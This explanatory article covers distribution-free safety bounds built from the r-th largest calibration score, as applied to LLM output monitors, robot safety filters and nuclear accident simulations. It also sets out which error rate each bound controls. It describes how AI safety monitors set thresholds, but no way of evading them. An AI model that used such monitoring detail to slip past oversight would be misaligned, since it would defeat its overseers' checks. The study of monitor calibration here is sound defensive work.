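# Safety bounds from ranked calibration scores: what the r-th largest score guarantees about unsafe inputs

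## Scores, thresholds and the error rates a safety bound can refer to

A safety filter is a program that decides whether to let an input through or stop it. The input may be a request to a chatbot, a passage a language model has just written, or a movement a robot plans to make. Many filters use a fixed rule to give each input a number, called the score, then accept inputs whose scores fall on one side of a threshold and flag the rest. Flagging can mean blocking the input or passing it to a human reviewer.

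One way to choose the threshold is to score a set of labelled examples, sort the scores, and use the r-th largest. A short calculation then bounds how often a new score will exceed the threshold, whatever the distribution of the scores. This makes the method attractive for filters built on neural networks, whose scores follow no known distribution. But the bound can apply to different error rates, depending on which examples were ranked, and published descriptions do not always distinguish between them.

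### From a score to a decision

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that score each action a robot proposes. If the score is too high, the filter refuses the action and hands control to a backup policy. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that watch a language model while it writes. A separate model estimates at each step how likely the text so far is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

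A high score means "looks suspicious" for the robot and "looks safe" for the text monitor. The choice doesn't affect the substance, since a minus sign turns one score into the other (and the r-th smallest score into the r-th largest), but it makes formulas easy to misread. Below, a high score means "looks safe" unless a source uses the opposite convention, and the filter accepts an input whose score is strictly above the threshold.

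Researchers often judge a score without fixing a threshold, usually by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) objects to this measure because an operator deploys a score and a threshold, together with a rule for combining several scores on the same task, and deals with the resulting alarms. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) makes the same point about programs that check language models' written reasoning, since people who rely on these programs need to know how often an accepted answer is wrong.

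The engineer cannot answer that from the score alone, because a classifier may output 0.9 for "safe" on inputs that are safe only half the time. To choose the threshold, the engineer needs a calibration set of n labelled samples. These samples must not have been used to build the score, because a model can fit the quirks of its training data and separate safe from unsafe inputs there far better than on new data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe held-out data as giving "an honest appraisal" of the model. In a typical procedure, Balaji fits each score on 30% of the problems, freezes it, sets the threshold on another 40%, and tests on the last 30%.

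### What "distribution-free" means

A distribution-free bound holds for every probability distribution the data might follow, so the user does not have to assume that the scores are normally distributed or that the model behind them performs well. The guarantees in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) are also finite-sample, which means they hold at the user's own sample size n and not just as n grows to infinity.

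The term is weaker than it may sound, because a guarantee still depends on assumptions about how the samples arise and applies only to the population that supplied the calibration set. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, point out that this population may differ from the one behind the training data. It should match the population for which the user wants the guarantee.

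A valid bound does not make a filter useful. Mootz and colleagues observe that a badly trained classifier gets the same bound on accepted unsafe actions as a good one, but typically refuses more safe actions. In the extreme case, where the score is unrelated to safety, a filter that stops 95% of unsafe inputs also stops about 95% of safe ones.

### Ranks, trials and reordering

The order statistics of a sample are its values in sorted order. Textbooks usually count from the smallest, but here it is more convenient to count from the largest, so T_r denotes the r-th largest calibration score. If the scores are 0.91, 0.84, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.40, then T_1 is 0.91, and T_2 and T_3 are both 0.84. Only one score lies strictly above T_3 because of the tie; if all five scores were different, two would. In general, at most r − 1 calibration scores lie strictly above T_r. Carlevaro and colleagues call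 r a "discarding parameter", since choosing T_r amounts to discarding the r − 1 largest scores and taking the maximum of the rest.

A new score strictly above the threshold is an exceedance. What kind of error it represents, if any, depends on the set-up. If the calibration samples are all unsafe and a high score means "looks safe", an exceedance by a new unsafe input means that an unsafe input gets through. Gao instead ranks safe samples by how suspicious they look, so an exceedance by a new safe sample is a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies in both cases. If the calibration set is too small to support any threshold at the level the user asked for, the procedure should abstain, meaning it issues no finite threshold.

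The arithmetic comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent trials that all succeed with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. ("Success" is only a name. In this subject it usually stands for an error.) An example from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, gives a feel for it. Suppose a driver-warning system has correctly raised an alert in all 30 dangerous situations on record. Does it miss fewer than 5% of such situations? A system that misses exactly 5% would still catch 30 out of 30 with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the clean record is weak evidence. With 100 situations the figure drops to 0.6%. The bound on T_r needs a sum of such terms to be small: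 under the binomial tail condition, the probability of at most r − 1 successes in n trials of probability ε is no more than δ.

Two samples are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. If they also come from the same distribution, they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that reordering the samples doesn't change their joint distribution.

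Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a small example of values that are exchangeable but not independent. A pair of values, each 0 or 1, is (0, 1) with probability 3/8, (1, 0) with probability 3/8, and (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. The values are not independent, because each is 1 with probability 1/2, but when the first is 1, the second is 1 with probability only 1/4. Luo and colleagues imagine a warning system tuned on snippets from many separate driving scenes and then used on several snippets from one new scene. Each new snippet can be exchangeable with the tuning data even though the new snippets depend on one another.

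### Two levels of probability

Safety bounds often take the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the risk is at most ε". The confidence and the risk are probabilities over different things.

For a given threshold, the filter makes the error in question on some fraction of new inputs. This fraction, the threshold's risk, is a fixed number that is not known exactly. The risk level ε is the largest risk the user will tolerate.

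The threshold itself came from a random calibration set, however, and another draw would have produced another threshold with another risk. The confidence 1 − δ is the probability, over those draws, that the risk comes out at ε or below:

Pr over calibration sets [ Pr over new inputs (error, given the threshold) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

If ε is 5%, δ is 10%, and 100 teams each collect their own calibration set, then on average at least 90 of them will get a threshold whose risk is 5% or less. Any others will have a higher risk, and a team can't tell from the guarantee which group it is in.

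This is a high-confidence guarantee. A marginal guarantee bounds the error probability averaged over both calibration sets and new inputs. If 50 of the teams had a risk of 1% and the other 50 a risk of 9%, the average would be 5%, so a marginal guarantee at 5% would hold even though half the teams were running a filter above that limit. Schirmer and colleagues, who calibrate their monitor both ways, call the high-confidence version stronger but note that it requires a more cautious threshold and typically a larger calibration set. "Stronger" seems right for someone who has to use a single threshold, but the high-confidence guarantee does not strictly imply the marginal one at the same ε. If 90 teams had a risk of 5% and ten had a risk of 60%, the high-confidence guarantee would hold, but the average risk would be 10.5%.

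Luo and colleagues can promise a 5% limit from only 30 dangerous situations because their guarantee is marginal. Mootz and colleagues also use a marginal guarantee, while Balaji and Gao ask for high confidence. A marginal guarantee requires only exchangeability, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues require i.i.d. data for their high-confidence results, because the empirical distribution of scores that are merely exchangeable need not converge to the true distribution as n grows.

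Balaji and Gao write α for the risk level. Mootz and colleagues write δ, which can be confusing because elsewhere in this literature δ stands for the chance that the calibration draw was unlucky.

### Four error rates

So far "the error" has been left open. Suppose that 10,000 inputs reach a filter and that 500 of them are unsafe. The filter accepts 9,000 inputs, of which 45 are unsafe. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

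| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 45 | 455 | 500 |
| Safe | 8,955 | 545 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Treating these proportions as probabilities gives four error rates. Three have the same 45 inputs in the numerator and differ only in the denominator.

| Error rate | Probability that | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint unsafe-acceptance probability | a new input is both unsafe and accepted | 45 / 10,000 | 0.45% |
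| Miss rate | an unsafe input is accepted | 45 / 500 | 9% |
| Unsafe share of accepted inputs | an accepted input is unsafe | 45 / 9,000 | 0.5% |
| False-alarm rate | a safe input is flagged | 545 / 9,500 | about 5.7% |

The relevant rate depends on who is using it. Someone estimating the total harm from a given volume of traffic needs the joint probability. Someone worried about an attacker needs the miss rate, because every input the attacker sends is unsafe. A user who sees only what the filter lets through cares about the unsafe share of accepted inputs, which Balaji calls the selective error. The false-alarm rate matters to whoever pays to review harmless inputs, and Gao sets a budget for it.

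The joint probability equals the miss rate times the proportion of inputs that are unsafe (9% × 5%). It also equals the unsafe share times the proportion of inputs accepted (0.5% × 90%). *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) obtains this second decomposition by sorting inputs into rejected, accepted and correct, and accepted and incorrect. The joint probability therefore cannot exceed the miss rate or the unsafe share, so an upper bound on either is also an upper bound on the joint probability.

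Apart from that inference, a bound on one rate does not bound another, and two variations on the example show how much the rates can differ. Suppose a very strict filter accepts only 100 of the 10,000 inputs, again including 45 unsafe ones. The joint probability is still 0.45% and the miss rate still 9%, but 45% of the accepted inputs are now unsafe, and the filter flags over 99% of the safe inputs. Now suppose a stream has only 45 unsafe inputs in 10,000 and the filter accepts everything. The joint probability and the unsafe share are both 0.45% and there are no false alarms, but the miss rate is 100%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which sets its threshold on safe samples, states that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the rate at which unsafe inputs go undetected.

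The rates also differ in how they respond to a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose the filter from the table is applied to a stream in which half the inputs are unsafe, and the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged. The miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but the joint probability rises tenfold to 4.5%, and the unsafe share of accepted inputs rises from 0.5% to about 8.7%.

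An error rate also needs a unit. If a monitor checks a harmless task at ten points, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Gao therefore asks operators to say whether they count alarms per check or per task before they quote a false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues count per output, and one low score anywhere in a text flags the whole text.

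### One phrase, several meanings

"The probability of an unsafe sample" could describe any of the first three rates in the table, and authors have used such wording loosely. The 2023 paper by Carlevaro and colleagues defines a safety region, the set of inputs a classifier accepts, by a bound on the joint probability, Pr(unsafe and in the region) ≤ ε. But it explains the formula as the probability of an unsafe input "conditioned to the event" that it lies in the region, which is the unsafe share. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) contains the same mismatch. Its abstract describes a bound on wrong labels "for points belonging to this set", while the formula in its introduction bounds the joint probability.

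Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the condition in their definition. They call a warning system ε-safe if it raises an alert with probability at least 1 − ε, given that the situation is unsafe. This limits the miss rate to at most ε. They define the false-alarm rate separately.

The confusion has practical consequences. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for software agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. The safeguard executes an action only if the estimated risk is low enough. The controlled loss is 1 when an action is both harmful and executed and 0 otherwise, averaged over all proposed actions, so the budget limits the joint probability. But the paper tells users that a budget of 0.01 ensures that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which reads most naturally as a claim about executed actions. If the safeguard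 executes a quarter of all proposed actions, a joint probability of 1% means that 4% of the executed actions are harmful.

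## Why the r-th largest score bounds the chance of a higher one

The theorem behind the bound on T_r uses only the order of the scores, so the bound holds whether the ranked samples are safe or unsafe and regardless of what a high score means.

Let q(t) be the probability that a new score lies strictly above t, and let B(k; n, p) be the probability of at most k successes in n independent trials that all succeed with probability p. The binomial tail condition is then B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ, or in full

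(1 − ε)^n + n · ε · (1 − ε)^(n − 1) + … + C(n, r − 1) · ε^(r − 1) · (1 − ε)^(n − r + 1) ≤ δ.

Carlevaro and colleagues build their safety regions on the theorem, which they take from the older literature on order statistics. If the n calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and the condition holds, then the threshold T_r satisfies q(T_r) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

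### The proof

Suppose first that the scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Then there is a score c with exactly a fraction ε of the population above it. If ε is 5%, c is the 95th percentile. The proof doesn't require the value of c, which is unknown, only that c is a fixed number that does not depend on the calibration set.

1. The bound fails if q(T_r) is greater than ε. Since q(t) never rises as t rises, and q(c) = ε, this can happen only if T_r lies below c.
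2. If T_r lies below c, so does every score that ranks after it. Only the r − 1 scores that rank ahead of T_r can then be above c.
3. Each calibration score has probability ε of landing above c, independently of the others. The number above c is therefore binomial with parameters n and ε, and the chance that it is r − 1 or less is B(r − 1; n, ε), which the condition keeps at or below δ.

The r = 1 case uses the largest score. The largest of 59 scores lies below the 95th percentile only if all 59 do, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. With 58 scores the probability would be 5.1%, so at ε = δ = 5% the smallest usable calibration set has 59 samples.

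The shape of the distribution affects where c lies, but a new draw has probability ε of landing above c whatever the shape. The bound therefore needs no model of the scores.

### The Beta law

The same argument works at every level, and so gives the whole distribution of the exceedance probability. Take any x between 0 and 1 in place of ε. For continuous scores, q(T_r) is greater than x exactly when at most r − 1 calibration scores lie above the point that a fraction x of the population exceeds. Hence

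Pr(q(T_r) ≤ x) = 1 − B(r − 1; n, x).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. Its density is

n! / ((r − 1)! · (n − r)!) · x^(r − 1) · (1 − x)^(n − r),

and each factor has a simple reading. For q(T_r) to be close to x, one score has to sit at the point with a fraction x of the population above it, r − 1 scores have to land above that point and n − r below it. The factorials count the ways to assign the n scores to these roles.

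The mean of this distribution is r/(n + 1), which also follows without calculus. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, r of which lie above T_r, and by symmetry a new score is equally likely to fall into any gap. A marginal guarantee bounds this mean. With n = 100 and r = 2, the exceedance probability averages about 2.0% over calibration sets, but it is above 4.66% for one calibration set in twenty.

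Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, points out that when a threshold is checked on a finite set of held-out scores, the observed fraction of exceedances varies with both the calibration draw and the test draw. The number of exceedances in the test then has a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability is itself drawn from a Beta distribution. In the example with n = 100 and r = 2, the true exceedance probability has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across calibration sets, and the observed fraction in a test of 100 new samples has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. A test result somewhat above ε is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

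### Ties

Real scores often repeat. If a language model grades inputs from 1 to 10, there are only ten possible scores, possibly none with exactly a fraction ε of the population above it. We can still prove the bound by attaching an independent random number between 0 and 1 to every score, old and new, and using it only to order equal scores. This order has no ties, so the Beta law holds for it exactly. A new score strictly above T_r still ranks above it in this order, and a new score equal to T_r may too. So the probability that a new score is strictly above T_r is at most a quantity that follows the Beta law. The random numbers are needed only for the proof, so nobody has to generate them.

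Ties thus make the bound conservative, as Hulsman and Gao both state, provided that only scores strictly above the threshold count as exceeding it. Suppose that 10% of the population has the top score of 1, and an engineer with 59 samples uses T_1 for a risk level of 5%. T_1 equals 1 unless all 59 samples score below 1, which has probability 0.9^59, or about 0.2%. No new score can exceed a T_1 of 1, so the bound fails for only about 0.2% of calibration sets, compared with 4.8% in the continuous case.

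If the programmer writes "at or above the threshold" instead of "above", then for the other 99.8% of calibration sets the filter acts on every input with a score of 1. Those inputs make up 10% of the population, which is twice the limit, so a guarantee that was almost always true becomes almost always false. Gao found this non-strict comparison in the threshold file for one of the experiments and replaced it before submission. No test score equaled a threshold, so the correction changed none of the decisions.

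Heavy ties can also make a guarantee hold trivially. Suppose the score in the last example is the label itself, 1 for an unsafe outcome and 0 for a safe one. The guarantee that q(T_1) is at most 5% still holds for 99.8% of calibration sets, although 10% of outcomes are unsafe, because no score can exceed a threshold of 1. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, work through a two-sample version of this case. They conclude that the theorem bounds the chance of exceeding the threshold and does not estimate the share of unsafe outcomes. They name three 2024 papers on control system safety that had used it as such an estimate. If all 59 outcomes had been safe, the engineer could draw a conclusion about the unsafe share, but the right tool for that is a confidence limit for a proportion.

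### The Clopper–Pearson limit

The standard limit of this kind comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. After x successes in n trials with unknown success probability p, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit at confidence 1 − δ is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would have probability exactly δ, or B(x; n, p) = δ. Clopper and Pearson's interval also has a lower limit and divides the error probability between the two, but a safety bound needs only the upper limit and can assign all of δ to it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this interval as by far the most widely used exact interval, meaning one whose true confidence never falls below the stated level, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

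With x = r − 1, the equation becomes B(r − 1; n, p) = δ. Since B falls as p rises, the solution for p is at most ε exactly when B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ, which is the binomial tail condition. So the theorem permits T_r as a threshold exactly when the upper Clopper–Pearson limit for r − 1 exceedances in n trials is at most ε. For n = 100 and r = 2, this limit is 4.66%, the same figure the Beta law gave.

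The match is surprising because Clopper and Pearson's trials have a fixed success probability and a random count. That setup would fit an engineer who chose a threshold in advance and then counted the calibration scores above it. When the threshold is T_r, the count is always r − 1 (barring ties), and the threshold is random because the engineer took it from the data.

That kind of choice normally requires a correction. Suppose the engineer tries 100 candidate thresholds on the same 100 scores, computes a Clopper–Pearson limit for each, and keeps the lowest threshold whose limit is at most 5%. The usual correction for lucky passes divides δ by the number of attempts, leaving 0.05% for each. Even T_1 would then fail, because 0.95^100 is about 0.6%, which is more than 0.05%.

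No such correction is necessary here because the candidates are nested. Every threshold that is too low lies below c, so at least as many calibration scores lie above it as above c. If any such threshold passes the check, c would pass too. Because c is fixed, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson reasoning applies to it, and its chance of passing is at most δ. The chance of choosing a threshold that is too low is therefore also at most δ.

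The argument applies when the engineer sets the risk level ε and the confidence 1 − δ before seeing the scores. The engineer may then look at the scores and choose a smaller rank than the largest valid one, since that only raises the threshold. Choosing the threshold from the scores and then deriving the risk level from it is unsafe. Suppose the engineer sees a wide gap between the fourth and fifth scores, sets a threshold there, and reports the Clopper–Pearson limit for that rank as the risk level. Each rank's limit holds with confidence 1 − δ on its own, but the limits for all ranks need not hold together with that confidence, and the engineer has picked one after seeing the data. Coppola and Mazo identify a similar error in one of the three control papers, where the risk level depended on the calibration draw.

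One advantage of using T_r as the threshold is that, for continuous scores, the Beta law makes the confidence of the limit exactly 1 − δ. At a fixed threshold, the Clopper–Pearson limit usually has more confidence than its nominal 1 − δ, sometimes much more, because a count can take only whole values. The rank must also be a whole number, so an engineer can't always get the exact limit they want. With 100 samples, an engineer who wants a limit of 5% has to use 4.66%, because the next rank gives 6.16%.

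### Choosing the rank

To use the theorem, the engineer fixes n, ε and δ and finds the largest r that satisfies the condition. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 5%, the sums are as follows.

| Rank r | B(r − 1; 100, 0.05) | Valid at δ = 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | yes |
| 2 | 3.7% | yes |
| 3 | 11.8% | no |
| 6 | 61.6% | no |

The largest valid rank is 2. At rank 6, shown in the last row, the exceedance rate in the population is above 5% for more than three calibration sets in five. The row is included because rank 6 looks like the natural choice, since exactly five of the 100 scores lie above T_6, giving an exceedance rate of 5% on the calibration set. Matching the calibration rate to the target doesn't reliably keep the population rate under it, and 95% confidence requires going down to rank 2.

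If no rank qualifies, the procedure abstains. With 50 samples, even T_1 has a failure probability of 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so no finite threshold qualifies at ε = δ = 5%. Gao, who follows this rule, points out that having 59 samples makes a threshold available but doesn't indicate how many unsafe inputs the monitor will catch with it.

*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) gives the smallest n for each rank at δ = 5%. The averages in the table are r/(n + 1).

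| Rank r | Smallest n for ε = 5% | Average exceedance probability | Smallest n for ε = 1% | Average exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 1.7% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 93 | 2.1% | 473 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 124 | 2.4% | 628 | 0.48% |
| 4 | 153 | 2.6% | 773 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 181 | 2.7% | 913 | 0.55% |

All the rows for a given ε carry the same guarantee, so 59 samples are enough to obtain it. But at every rank in the table, the threshold is stricter on average than the guarantee requires, and collecting more samples, such as 181, reduces that excess. At r = 1, a user who tolerates a 5% chance of a higher score gets a 1.7% chance on average. With 1,000 samples, the largest valid rank is 39 and the average is 3.9%.

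How much that matters depends on which errors the filter makes when its threshold is too high. If the engineer ranked unsafe samples by how safe they look, a higher threshold makes the filter flag more safe inputs. If the engineer ranked safe samples by how suspicious they look, a higher threshold lets more unsafe inputs go unflagged. At r = 1, a single extreme score becomes the threshold and can cause either problem. At larger r, the procedure discards that score.

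Hallee and Metzroth measured the effect on a standard normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The largest of 59 draws averaged 2.313, or 40.6% too high, and the fifth largest of 181 averaged 1.954, or 18.8% too high. These percentages depend on where the scale has its zero, so they would differ for a temperature, but the estimates would still be too high on average. For their laboratory's reactor safety calculations, they recommended the fourth largest of 153. On average it estimates the 97.7th percentile instead of the 95th, which they accepted because their existing method, which assumes a particular distribution, used 1,200 runs to get within about 3%.

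### Small risk levels

For r = 1 the condition is (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the required number of samples is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the engineer needs about 3/ε samples, or 300 for a risk of 1% and 3,000 for a risk of 0.1%.

Higher ranks have no such closed form, but Carlevaro and colleagues give an explicit bound that is sufficient. If r is εn/2, rounded up, then the binomial tail condition holds whenever

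n ≥ (7.47/ε) · ln(1/δ).

The constant 7.47 can be derived approximately from a standard inequality for binomial tails. The expected number of calibration scores above c is εn, and the bound fails only if fewer than half that many exceed c. By the inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−εn/8). Setting this equal to δ gives the same formula with 8 in place of 7.47, and a slightly sharper inequality accounts for the difference.

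The explicit bound is useful for planning but more conservative than necessary for setting a threshold. At ε = δ = 5%, it gives 448 samples and r = 12. With r still equal to εn/2 rounded up, the exact condition holds with 181 samples and r = 5. There is little reason to use the approximation once the data are in, since a computer can evaluate the exact sum instantly. Under the explicit bound, halving ε doubles the required number of samples, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by only 2.3.

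The constant also depends on how close the engineer wants r to be to εn, the average number of scores that would exceed a perfectly placed threshold. Carlevaro and colleagues' general formula gives a constant of 7.47 when r is half of εn and about 200 when r is nine tenths of it. At ε = δ = 5%, the first constant requires 448 samples and the second about 12,000.

For a risk level of one in a million at 95% confidence, the r = 1 formula requires 2,995,731 samples, all drawn from the population in question and correctly labeled. The explicit bound for r near εn/2 requires more than 22 million. A better classifier doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because the formula doesn't depend on the quality of the score. An engineer with 3,000 samples can support a claim of about one in a thousand. Any stronger claim requires something more, such as assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

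### Tolerance limits

*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), published by Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the theorem to industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted a statistical counterpart to the tolerance intervals that manufacturers use to accept or reject parts. Such an interval would be calculated from a sample and contain a stated proportion of the whole output with a stated confidence. Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 that order statistics can serve as its endpoints whatever the distribution. T_r is an upper tolerance limit in this sense. A "95/95" limit has at least 95% of the population at or below it with 95% confidence, which corresponds to ε = δ = 5%.

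Abraham Wald extended Wilks's method to several variables at once in 1943. Scheffé and Tukey dealt with ties in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics* (1945). Until then, work on tolerance limits had assumed that the population has a continuous probability density. Scheffé and Tukey weakened this assumption to a continuous distribution function, then modified the limits so that they hold for any distribution. In 1947 Tukey generalised the intervals to regions of any shape.

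Before computers, the equation was hard to solve in practice. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) gives curves for confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% and samples of up to 500. A reader could use them to look up the proportion of the population that the region covers for a given sample size. The curves depend on how many "blocks" (gaps between neighbouring sample values) lie outside the region, not on where those blocks are. The range from the smallest to the largest sample value leaves out two blocks, one at each end, and the region up to the second largest value leaves out two at the top. Both therefore need 93 samples to cover at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence.

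The same binomial sum appeared much later in conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's output into a set of answers with guaranteed coverage. Coppola and Mazo take their version from a 2012 theorem by Vladimir Vovk. Hulsman shows that the conformal version follows from Wilks's theorem, because the conformal score turns each labelled example into a single number and the theorem applies to those numbers.

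### The 59 runs of nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear engineers routinely use the r = 1 case. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the reactor core heats up. One safety criterion requires the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to stay within 1200 °C with a probability of at least 95% (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*). Engineers simulate the accident because they cannot stage it.

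For years American rules required the simulations to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the rule in 1989 to permit realistic models, as long as an uncertainty analysis showed that the plant would meet the criteria "with a high level of probability". The rule did not specify this probability. Regulatory Guide 1.157, from the same year, set it at 95% but barely covered the further uncertainty from running the simulation only a limited number of times. The German safety organisation GRS accounted for that uncertainty by using Wilks's method with a confidence level of 95%. Most methodologies of this kind adopted the approach, and regulators began to specify both the probability and the confidence level.

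The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the simulation, records the peak temperature, and repeats this until there are 59 independent results. The highest is T_1. If T_1 is below the limit of 1200 °C, the analyst can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such simulated accidents would exceed the limit. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity in the industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

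Mendizábal Sanz also describes bounding the probability of exceeding 1200 °C directly, instead of estimating a percentile and comparing it with the limit. Each method of one type has a counterpart of the other, and the counterpart of Wilks's method is the Clopper–Pearson limit. With zero exceedances in 59 runs, it gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the probability of exceeding 1200 °C.

A nuclear analyst has an advantage over the engineer of a safety filter, since each new sample takes only computing time and is independent of the others by construction. But the 59 runs account only for sampling error. If the simulation underestimates the temperature, or the analyst chose the wrong distributions for the inputs, that error affects all 59 results and the limit computed from them.

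## Calibrating on unsafe samples: two different guarantees

A nuclear analyst's 59 runs all simulate the same accident, but a safety filter's calibration set usually mixes safe and unsafe inputs. The engineer therefore has to decide which inputs count as trials in the binomial tail condition. Suppose the engineer draws 1,000 inputs from the stream the filter will handle, and expert reviewers label 50 of them unsafe. A high score means the input looks safe, and the filter accepts inputs that score strictly above the threshold.

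To limit unsafe acceptances, the engineer ranks the 50 unsafe samples by score and sets the threshold near the top of that ranking. Using 1,000 as the number of trials then gives a valid bound on the joint unsafe-acceptance probability, while using 50 gives a valid bound on the miss rate.

### The safety-region theorem

The 2023 paper by Carlevaro and colleagues proves the bound on the joint probability. Let n be the size of the whole calibration set and n_U the number of unsafe samples in it. The engineer picks a rank r for which B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ and sets the threshold at the r-th largest score among the unsafe samples. If there are fewer than r unsafe samples, the filter accepts every input. If the n samples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

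Pr(a new input is unsafe and accepted) ≤ ε.

For a joint risk of 1% at 95% confidence, the largest valid rank with 1,000 samples is 5. In 1,000 trials, each with a 1% chance of success, the probability of at most four successes is 2.9%, which is within the 5% limit, while the probability of at most five is 6.6%, which exceeds it. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest unsafe score and, barring ties, four of the 50 known unsafe inputs score above it.

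The proof turns each labelled sample into a single number so that the order-statistic theorem applies. It replaces an unsafe sample's score s with s/(1 + |s|), which lies between −1 and 1 and preserves the order of the scores. It gives every safe sample a score of −1, below all the unsafe ones, regardless of its real score. The resulting 1,000 numbers are independent draws from one distribution. So with confidence 1 − δ, the number for a new input exceeds the r-th largest of the 1,000 with probability at most ε.

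It remains to work out what such an exceedance means. With at least r unsafe samples, the r largest numbers all belong to unsafe samples, so the r-th largest of the 1,000 is also the r-th largest of the 50. A new safe input can't exceed it, because its number is −1. A new unsafe input exceeds it exactly when its real score is above the threshold, in which case the filter accepts it. An exceedance is therefore the event "unsafe and accepted". (In the example, 950 of the numbers are tied at −1, so the proof needs a version of the order-statistic theorem that allows ties.)

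Safe samples count even though the method ignores their scores. If c is the fixed score for which exactly 1% of all inputs are both unsafe and above c, then each of the 1,000 samples had a 1% chance of being such an input, and each safe sample is a trial in which this did not happen.

For the same reason, the engineer can't enlarge the calibration set with safe inputs from elsewhere. With 1,000 extra safe inputs, n would be 2,000 and the condition would appear to allow rank 13. A threshold at the 13th-highest of 50 unsafe scores lets through about 25% of unsafe inputs on average. If 5% of the real stream is unsafe, the joint probability is about 1.3%, which is over the limit.

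### When fewer than r unsafe samples appear

Suppose the reviewers find only three unsafe inputs among the 1,000. The fifth-largest number is then −1, and a new input's number exceeds −1 exactly when the input is unsafe, so the bound limits the unsafe share of the whole stream to 1%. A filter that accepts everything meets that limit, so the theorem allows the whole input space as the safety region.

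The rule is consistent with the guarantee, although it looks reckless. If more than 1% of the stream were unsafe, less than 2.9% of calibration sets would contain four or fewer unsafe samples. If only 0.5% of the stream is unsafe, 44% of calibration sets do. The filter then accepts everything, including the inputs that the reviewers have just labelled unsafe. The joint probability that an input is unsafe and accepted is 0.5%, which satisfies the guarantee, but the miss rate is 100%.

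The engineer does not have to accept every input. Raising the threshold cannot increase the joint probability, so the guarantee still holds if the engineer sets the threshold to the highest unsafe score.

The theorem bounds a joint probability, although the 2023 paper once describes it as conditional. In *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification*, Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to neural networks that sort images into two classes. One of their datasets contains 5,856 chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". With ε set to 1%, they write that "at most 1%" of pneumonia images still pass as normal, which describes a miss rate. But the theorem limits the proportion of all images that both show pneumonia and pass as normal. If 2% of patients in a screening programme have pneumonia, a classifier could meet the 1% limit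 and still miss half the cases.

### Scalable classifiers and nested regions

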